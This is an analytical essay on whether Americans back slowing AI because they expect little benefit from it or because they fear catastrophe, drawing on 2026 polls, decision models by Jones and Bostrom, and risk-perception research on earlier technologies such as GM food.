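# Does low expected benefit explain public support for slowing AI?

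## What the public is asked about the pace of AI

Most adults in the United States think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% found the pace too fast, 8% found it too slow, and about a quarter were content with it. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast." The margin of error was 2.9 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 56-point gap between "too fast" and "too slow." Other polls found similar results, with 63% saying "too fast" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026).

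Some observers attribute public support for slowing AI to fear that it might end in catastrophe. Others suspect that people may expect little good from AI, for themselves or for anyone else, and so think they would lose little from a delay. The difference matters because a cure for cancer developed with AI might do more to win over people who see no use in AI than people who expect it to kill them.

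The 64% cannot settle this alone, partly because of what the pollsters asked.

### Too fast, pause, ban, regulate

A person's *pace preference* is whether they want AI development to go faster, stay as it is, slow down or stop. The AP-NORC question comes close to measuring this, since people who find the pace too fast would presumably like a slower one. But respondents could not say how much slower, whether they wanted government action, or whether they would rather AI development stop altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published a week before the AP-NORC interviews, reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

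Some survey questions about the pace of AI don't measure what pace people want. For example, a slight majority of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This answer depends on what they had expected, so someone who welcomed the speed could also give it.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to some or all AI development. Pollsters have asked about pauses that differ in what they would halt and what would end them. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from the summer of 2025, reports a question about a pause only on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025),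 a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause with no end date, lasting until there is proof of safety. A respondent who doubts that anyone could ever supply such proof is in effect answering a question about a *ban*, a permanent prohibition.

*Regulation* means rules about how companies build, test or sell AI, and such rules don't necessarily slow its development. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI should be more or less regulated, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate it. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots can answer "much more regulated" without having a view on how fast research should move.

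The clearest example of how much the choice of question matters is a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, ran on June 10–11. Asked to choose between an outright ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same poll to support their position.

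A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause. They may prefer mandatory testing, or think a six-month halt is too short to achieve anything. They may also worry that China would carry on. President Trump has given that reason for resisting a slowdown, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Someone with no complaint about today's pace could also favor Verasight's pause, because it would apply only to systems that outperform people at most tasks.

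Advocates sometimes treat support for one of these things as support for another. In April, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) circulated a memo with a section on how Americans are demanding stronger regulation of AI. The section cited a Fox News result and summarized it as 80% of voters wanting to "go slow". Those voters had favored a careful approach to development. Many of them may also want slower development and laws, but the Fox News figure is weak evidence of either.

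### A question with both explanations inside it

*More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports the results of an earlier Verasight question about speed, which 1,000 adults answered in January 2024. Respondents first read that some people want to speed AI up "because it will bring technology which makes our lives better and our economies richer", and then that others want to slow it down "because it poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". They placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). Forty-seven percent chose the slow side, including about half of them who chose 7, while 24% chose the fast side and 29% chose the middle.

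An answer of 7 doesn't show why a person chose it. One person might think the promised riches are hype, another might think AI may kill everyone, and a third might be a taxi driver worried about losing work. The wording fits the first person least, because neither of the two positions it describes is that AI won't do much good. The 29% in the middle are also hard to interpret, because someone who sees great promise and great danger could give the same answer as someone who has never thought about it.

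YouGov's pause question of April 2023 was more one-sided. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but read nothing about benefits. The firm repeated the question that month with three separate groups. Support for the pause was 58% with no argument attached, 61% with the argument for it, and 60% with arguments on both sides. The arguments barely changed the level of support, at least for that pause, but these results don't show which reasons, if any, respondents had in mind.

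### Kinds of good and kinds of harm

*Perceived benefit* is how much good a person expects from AI, whatever its real effects. It includes *personal benefit*, the good they expect AI to do for themselves, and *social benefit*, the good they expect it to do for society as a whole. Asking about the two separately is useful because the answers can differ. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 31% expected positive effects on society and 31% expected positive effects on their own lives, but 46% expected negative effects on society and only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives.

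These questions were about AI's net effect, though, so they measure perceived benefit imperfectly. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also wreck the labor market may well answer "negative", the same answer as someone who expects only harm. YouGov (2025) asked whether the benefits of AI for society outweigh the drawbacks, which has the same problem. To test whether people want AI slowed because they expect little benefit from it, a researcher needs to ask about the benefits alone.

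*Catastrophe risk* is the chance a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Ordinary harm* is expected damage short of that, such as lost jobs, lost privacy or misinformation. Most polls about AI "risks" or "concern" mix the two, so a high score is not enough by itself to show that people fear catastrophe.

In the AP-NORC poll, for example, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Keeping AI under human control might mean preventing a machine from seizing power or having a person review a loan application. Respondents may not separate the two kinds of harm either. A truck driver from rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was the potential loss of jobs, including his own, and then brought up the film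 *Terminator*, in which robots kill people.

People answer differently when pollsters ask about extinction separately from other harms. YouGov's spring survey asked about fifteen possible harms and, later, about AI causing the end of the human race. Among those shown the relevant items, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (fabricated video and audio) and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. If YouGov had asked a single question about "risk", many of these people would have appeared highly worried even though extinction was far from their main concern.

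Even a question about extinction may not measure catastrophe risk in the sense defined above. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. In YouGov's survey, 45% were somewhat or very concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. The polls used different samples, months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but it is surely easier to worry about a potential threat than about an actual end. Concern also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sensibly be very concerned about it.

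### Who holds which explanation

The *low-benefit explanation* is that people favor slowing AI mainly because they expect little good from it. The *high-risk explanation* is that they favor slowing it mainly because they think catastrophe is likely enough to matter. The same person could have both reasons, so the explanations conflict only over which one is the main reason. Both would be wrong if most of the support came from concern about ordinary harms, such as a truck driver's fear of losing his job.

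The best-known statement on the low-benefit side comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy on AI unless it used the technology to "do something useful" (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). The uses he had in mind included improving health, education and the efficiency of the public sector (GMX, *Microsoft CEO says companies will lose ‘the social permission’ to use energy*).

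Like the low-benefit explanation, Nadella's remarks assume that the public tolerates AI in proportion to the good it sees. But he was making a forecast about electricity use, not explaining a poll or why people already think AI is moving too fast. Another remark from Davos, that the benefits must be "much more evenly spread", is less relevant than it sounds, because in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) it concerns whether AI is a financial bubble.

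A more direct version appeared on the Ukrainian site InternetUA on August 21, 2026. In *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (roughly, "AI cannot win people's affection"), Сизов (2026) reviews several American polls, including the YouGov finding that over 70% think AI is developing too fast. Сизов sees a common theme in them, that consumers do not see AI improving their lives but still have to cover the costs. This combines a lack of benefit with a complaint about cost, which is strictly speaking an ordinary harm.

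Campaigners tend to interpret similar polls as showing concern about safety. The Future of Life Institute published its survey in October 2025 and contrasted the companies' race toward human-level systems with the 5% of adults who want such technology "as quickly as possible". The AI Policy Institute titled its June 2026 findings the "AI Safety Majority Report" and emphasized the 86% of voters who want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people can want AI to be safe without expecting it to cause a catastrophe, so majority support for safety does not show that most people fear one.

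Journalists have been blunter. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interpreted a September Politico poll as showing that most Americans now accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. This is closer to the high-risk explanation, but it doesn't show that this belief is why people want AI slowed. They could believe the warnings and want it slowed for another reason.

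### How to read a standardized coefficient

To test whether low expected benefit explains support for slowing AI, researchers compare individual respondents. They check whether people who expect less good from AI are more supportive of slowing it than others who think catastrophe is equally likely. They also check whether people who think catastrophe is more likely are more supportive than others who expect the same amount of good. They usually use a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome differs with one predictor while holding the others fixed.

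The predictors come in different units, such as a five-point rating of benefit or a percentage chance of disaster, and it isn't obvious whether one point on the rating is a bigger step than ten percentage points on the other. Researchers therefore often measure every variable in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of people's answers from the average. A *standardized coefficient* is how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others are held fixed.

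Answers on Verasight's seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Suppose a researcher also measured perceived benefit and catastrophe risk, and found standardized coefficients of −0.30 and +0.15 (both numbers are invented). Perceived benefit would then be the stronger predictor. Among people who give catastrophe the same chance, those whose perceived benefit is one standard deviation higher would on average be 0.30 × 1.9, or about 0.6 points, closer to "speed up". At equal perceived benefit, one standard deviation more perceived catastrophe risk would go with an average answer about 0.3 points closer to "slow down".

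Perceived benefit is the stronger predictor, but it may not be the cause. People may judge both the benefit and the risk of AI from one overall feeling about it, a habit psychologists call the *affect heuristic*, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate with a regression. The coefficients also describe only differences between people. If nearly everyone expected little good from AI, perceived benefit would hardly vary and could not account for much of the difference between respondents, but it might still be the reason why 64% of them, and not 30%, think AI is moving too fast.

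## How low benefit and high risk can each lead to a preference for slowing down

Imagine that a person could have AI development delayed by one year. The delay would cost them the benefit, *b*, that they expected from that year of progress. It might also lower the chance of a catastrophe by some amount, *r*. If *L* is how much they would lose in a catastrophe, this reduction is worth *r* times *L* to them. Finally, the delay would spare them some ordinary harm, *h*. The unit for *b*, *L* and *h* can be anything that measures how much the person cares, as long as it is the same for all three. The person should prefer the delay when

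*rL* + *h* > *b*

The smallest risk reduction that justifies the delay is therefore (*b* − *h*)/*L*.

Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and *h* is zero. Someone who expects little from a year of AI progress, with *b* = 2, should want the delay if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone with *b* = 20 should want it only if it lowers the chance by more than 2 points. If both believe that a year's delay would lower the chance by 1 point, they agree about the danger, but only the person who expects little should want to wait. Two people who both have *b* = 20 could also disagree. If one thinks the delay would lower the chance by 1 point and the other thinks 3, only the second should want to wait.

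Ordinary harm can also lead someone to prefer slowing down. A truck driver might expect AI to save him some paperwork (*b* = 2) and endanger his job (*h* = 3). He should want the delay even if he is certain that AI will never cause a catastrophe.

But if *b*, *h* and *r* are all zero, the person is indifferent, because they neither lose nor gain by waiting. Low benefit alone never makes someone want to slow AI down, but it does mean that a small reason is enough. Someone who says that AI is useless and should therefore be slowed down presumably also has a small reason in mind, such as a higher electricity bill.

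### How small the threshold can be

The numbers above are arbitrary, but economists put prices on the risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If *L* is $10 million, someone who would pay $500 to avoid losing a year of AI progress should accept the delay if it lowers their risk of death by just 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. This counts only the person's own life, and few people weigh such small probabilities this carefully. Still, a delay can make sense to someone who expects a few conveniences from AI, even if they think catastrophe is unlikely.

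The threshold depends on *r*, the amount by which a delay would lower the risk, rather than on how likely the person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% but thinks another year would change nothing has *r* = 0. If another person puts the chance at 5% but thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the danger, their *r* is 0.5 percentage points, so they have a better reason to want a delay. A survey that measures only how likely people think catastrophe is could miss this difference.

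Nobody knows how large *r* is. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. *r* could even be negative. Gan separates the danger of having a given AI system in the world, which builds up every month, from the danger of developing a stronger one, which depends on how far developers go, not how fast. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so without enough safety progress it would add to the total danger.

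The model also assumes that people judge benefit and risk separately, which is less true the more they rely on the affect heuristic.

### What "explains" can mean

The claim that low expected benefit explains support for slowing AI could be about why the average person favors slowing, why some people favor it more than others, or what would change their minds. These three questions can have different answers.

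In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone has *L* = 1,000, *b* = 3 and *h* = 2. Sixty of them think a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and forty think it would lower it by 0.05. The sixty want the delay because they expect to gain 2 + 2 = 4 and lose 3. The forty oppose it because they expect to gain only 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for the same loss.

The people in a neighboring town are the same except that everyone has *b* = 20, and nobody there wants a delay. Low expected benefit explains why the average person favors slowing in the first town but not in the second. But it can't explain why the sixty and the forty in the first town disagree, because the two groups differ only in their beliefs about risk.

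The factor that can change people's minds may not be one that explains their disagreement. Suppose the townspeople distrust everything AI companies promise, so advertising can't raise *b*, and no one can persuade the sixty that a delay wouldn't make AI safer. The government then guarantees the wages of anyone who loses a job to AI. This reduces ordinary harm, *h*, to zero, although *h* explained none of the disagreement within the town. The sixty now gain only 2 from the delay and still lose 3, so the majority for slowing disappears.

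Even the answer about the average person depends on the comparison. In a third town, where *b* is 3 and *h* is 2 but nobody thinks a delay would prevent any catastrophe, there would be no support for slowing either. When that town is the comparison, the risk explains the majority. The claim that low benefit is the main reason for the American majority therefore needs a stated comparison.

### Delay and permanent stop

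A permanent stop takes away the benefit of every future year and, if it works, removes the whole risk. Suppose someone expects a benefit of 2 a year for 40 years, or 80 in total, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. With *L* = 1,000 and no ordinary harm, they would gain 50 from a stop and lose 80, so they should oppose it. But if a one-year delay would lower the risk to 4.5%, they would gain 5 from it and lose 2. This person should want AI slowed but not stopped, as the Americans in the CBS News headline did.

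Conversely, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a one-year delay would not change it, should oppose the delay but support a permanent stop, which gains 100 and loses 80.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his models, first circulated in a 2023 working paper (*The A.I. Dilemma*), society trades faster growth against a chance of extinction.

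In the simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones chose the growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt and says his risk figures are made up.

To compare the two, he needs the value of a year of life. He puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, where average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and a loss of 6% (1% × 6), so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should shut the AI down immediately.

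Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop eventually. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for more money, and once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the gamble is no longer worthwhile. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

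In Jones's other model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that will either kill everyone immediately or permanently speed up growth. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting the AI would still be worthwhile.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
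|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because well-being then has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. Infinite consumption could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver about half the value of that.

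This ceiling doesn't apply to the benefit of living longer. If the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. People are then weighing a chance of losing years of life against a chance of gaining them, so it matters much less how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

Faster growth and longer life would both raise *b*, but by very different amounts. A comfortable person could believe the forecasts of an AI boom and still see little benefit in it (a low *b*), because more consumption would do little for them. By the same reasoning, poorer people should be more willing to take the risk, since the same growth is worth more to them. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the paper, Jones adds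 that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

All of this bears more directly on a permanent stop than on a delay. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait while investment in safety lowers the risk, but he leaves that option out of his models. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, a pause of some length was the best choice under some assumptions.

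### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers both stopping and delaying the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of their condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Their remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

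That figure depends almost entirely on the expected benefit. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%. If it would add nothing to the length or quality of life, no risk is acceptable. A person can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still oppose superintelligence because they don't believe the 1,400-year estimate.

Bostrom then allows for delay. About 2.5% of people die each year while waiting for safer AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is 20% today. Waiting a year then means the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that had an 80% chance of going well. The loss is slightly less than 2 percentage points, because some people would also die in the year after a successful launch. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting at first gains slightly more than 2 points a year. The gain and loss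 nearly cancel out, and the best delay is about eight months. If research removes half the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it removes only 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

At a 20% risk of killing everyone, a permanent stop would be a terrible mistake on Bostrom's assumptions, but a short delay could be sensible. These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and never falls, people who value all future years equally should launch immediately, while those who value each year 3% less than the one before should never launch.

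Bostrom would also prefer a late pause to an early one, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve fastest once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could then study the system itself.

He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may decide "not today", and decide the same on the next date. Each delay could seem minor, even if nobody would have chosen to give up superintelligence for good.

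### Who loses by waiting

In Bostrom's model, delay harms people mainly because they might die before the benefits arrive, and that risk varies widely between people. Suppose that medicine developed with AI would be worth 500 to someone on the scale used earlier. A one-year delay gives a healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying that year an expected loss of 0.5, and a patient with a 20% chance an expected loss of 100. With *L* = 1,000, the young adult should accept the delay if it reduces risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, while the patient should require a reduction of at least 10 points. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

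Bostrom acknowledges that a grandmother might still prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Illness also makes delay worse only for people who expect AI to help them. A cancer patient who thinks AI will produce chatbots but not treatments has no more reason than anyone else to want it sooner.

Expecting AI to do a lot of good for society may not be enough either. A warehouse worker might think AI will make the country much richer but that nearly all the money will go to shareholders. She could honestly tell a pollster that its social benefit will be large. But her *b* includes only her own share and whatever value she places on other people's gains, and she may place little value on making rich people richer. She might even count the growing gap as a harm. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took this worry much further, arguing that the powerful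 could align AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. For anyone who believes that, even a technically successful launch could be a disaster.

### What people would actually choose

Jones and Bostrom worked out what it would be reasonable to prefer given certain values and beliefs, not what the public does prefer. According to SIEPR, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their rational interests because they hold different beliefs about AI, care about future generations, misjudge their own interests or say what is socially acceptable.

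Several critics think Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years captures neither. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a longer wait, but concern for aging parents favors a shorter one. He left people's wish for the world to survive for a separate analysis.

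This objection concerns *L* more than *b*. Someone who cares deeply about humanity's future might have *L* = 10,000 instead of 1,000. If they also expect a great deal from AI, with *b* = 20, their threshold is 0.2 points, the same as for someone with *L* = 1,000 and *b* = 2. So being willing to delay AI for a small gain in safety doesn't prove that a person expects little good from it.

It is uncertain whether many people have such a large *L*. Another commenter doubted it, citing falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Others answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified by a future in which everyone lived happily but no more children were born. Both sides were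 mostly inferring what people value from what governments and families do, but cost and the difficulty of predicting the future also affect those actions.

Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* makes the most direct claim about the public. He criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and expects that they would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. This is only his guess, but a survey could test it.

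## What studies of earlier technologies found about benefit and risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk society accepts in return for a given benefit. He used accident statistics and prices rather than surveys, because he assumed that people had already settled on a tolerable balance of risk and benefit for long-established activities. For each activity he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure, and he calculated the benefit in dollars from what people spent on the activity or earned from it.

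Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, like skiing, than from ones they have little control over, like the electricity supply.

But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), a commentary on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen mention an alternative, the psychometric survey, which turns people's own judgments into numbers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published such a survey, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, in 1978. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, and asked about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear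 power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risks. Both groups also said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

The participants thought most of the risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's settled balance. How risky they considered an activity had little relation to how beneficial they considered it. But they said they would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, just as the threshold for accepting a delay, (*b* − *h*)/*L*, rises with *b*. The risk they would accept also depended on features other than the number of deaths, such as whether people dreaded the danger and whether they felt they understood it. Nuclear power, for example, often feels less safe than cars, although cars kill far more people.

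### Why useful things seem safe

The higher people rate the risk of something, the lower they usually rate its benefit. They tend to rate smoking and food additives high on risk and low on benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics low on risk and high on benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that in reality benefit and risk should tend to rise together, because a very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but governments are likely to ban a dangerous one that does no good.

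Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this inverse relation between perceived benefit and risk depended on how much a person liked the activity being rated. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. They suggested that liking shaped both ratings, as the affect heuristic implies. Researchers have since found the same inverse relation in opinions about AI.

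Part of the pattern reflects real differences between technologies. Vaccines are safer and more useful than cigarettes, so even a well-informed person would rate them lower in risk and higher in benefit. Many people's ratings of the same technology are more revealing. If those who see more benefit in cell phones also see less risk in them, the pattern must come from differences between the people, since they are all rating the same thing.

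Even then, people might have produced the pattern by reasoning. Someone asked how risky air travel is could subtract its benefit from its danger and report the difference.

To test this, Finucane and colleagues hurried some people, which left them less time for such calculations and should have made them rely more on feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Twenty-eight had about five seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. The correlations averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other group. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 in the hurried group and +0.07 in the other.

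The inverse relation was weak when people took their time. The groups were small, though, and the difference between them went the expected way for 19 of the 23 items but was statistically significant for only five. Finucane and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found stronger relations partly because participants worked quickly through a long list of tasks. People answering an opinion poll about AI may well do the same.

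### What information about one does to the other

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 213 students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each group's texts described either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and federal oversight, but didn't mention any benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

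Most of the other texts had similar side effects, but individual students were less consistent than the averages suggest. A text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts. It stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment, but not the timed one, using the same texts and 1,552 people, half American and half British. The table shows how ratings of benefit changed after people read about risk, and how ratings of risk changed after they read about benefit.

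| What people read | Rating the text was not about | Change the affect heuristic predicts | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. The exception is the low-benefit texts, which convinced people that the benefits were small but didn't make the technologies seem riskier. In the original experiment, low-benefit texts also didn't raise the perceived risk of either nuclear power or food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning that benefits are small may not provoke much feeling, or that people sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

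If this asymmetry holds for AI, people who become afraid of AI will also see less use in it, but seeing little use in it won't make people afraid. Fear could then cause some of the low expected benefit that pollsters record. A regression that holds perceived benefit fixed would understate how much fear increases support for slowing AI, because it would leave out the part of the effect that comes from fear lowering perceived benefit.

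Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original study nor theirs shows that feelings connect the two ratings. A reader who learns that nuclear plants are accident-prone might simply infer that they will supply less power. Trust could also connect the ratings. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000) reports a survey of students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The relation between perceived risk and benefit shrank once the analysis accounted for trust in the people and institutions involved. Someone who distrusts AI companies might likewise doubt both their promises and their safety claims.

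### Genetically modified food

The closest precedent for the low-benefit explanation is European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, argued that many Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. Industry and regulators had tended to assume that the public misunderstood the risks and needed better information, because scientific assessments had identified no unique risks from GM food.

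The idea came from group discussions in ten European countries. Participants asked why anyone would alter good food when the shops were already full of it, and why society should take any risk to do so. They were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology. Since these small groups were not representative, Gaskell and colleagues turned to a 1999 Eurobarometer survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. The researchers sorted 4,524 respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

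| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of this group who wanted it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefit, no risk | 6% | 27% |
| Risk, no benefit | 62% | 17% |

The table leaves out people who were neutral or didn't know, so the 62% isn't a share of all Europeans. But the table still shows which belief was more strongly associated with support. Among people who saw a risk, those who also saw a benefit were 35 points more likely to want GM food encouraged. Among people who saw a benefit, those who also saw a risk were 29 points less likely to want this. Among people who saw no benefit, the gap between those who did and didn't see a risk was only 10 points.

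A regression gave a similar result, with standardized coefficients of 0.56 for benefit and −0.34 for risk. These are not quite comparable, because the model also let the effect of each belief depend on the other. In a simpler model that held trust, knowledge, gender, education and optimism about technology fixed, support was 0.26 points higher for each extra point on the five-point benefit question and 0.16 points lower for each extra point on the risk question. Benefit was the stronger predictor, though not overwhelmingly so, and the model left 73% of the variation in support unexplained.

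Moral judgments may explain some of the rest. In the same team's earlier analysis of seven uses of biotechnology, the standardized coefficients were between 0.5 and 0.7 for usefulness and for moral acceptability, but typically between 0.2 and 0.35 in size for risk. People can object to a technology on moral grounds that neither the low-benefit nor the high-risk explanation covers.

Gaskell and colleagues put more emphasis on how beliefs about benefit and risk interacted. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, predicted support fell by about 0.7 points between the lowest and highest perceived risk, compared with only about 0.3 among those who saw no benefit. They tentatively suggested that people who saw no benefit stopped thinking about the matter at that point and so ignored the risk.

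But people who weigh everything carefully would produce much the same pattern. If *b* is zero, they have no reason to want even a perfectly safe technology, so their opinion of the risk doesn't affect their support. When *b* is large, the risk can determine whether they support it. The survey can't distinguish people who ignore the risk from people who considered it and found that it didn't change their answer.

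A lack of benefit alone also seems unlikely to have made people want GM food held back, although Gaskell and colleagues call it "a sufficient condition for rejection". The best test is the 6% who saw neither benefit nor risk. Most of them did not want GM food encouraged, but indifference could explain that, since not wanting a technology encouraged is a weaker position than wanting the government to restrain it. Most of those who saw no benefit also saw a risk, which gave them a reason to want GM food restrained.

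### Which came first, the dislike or the doubt?

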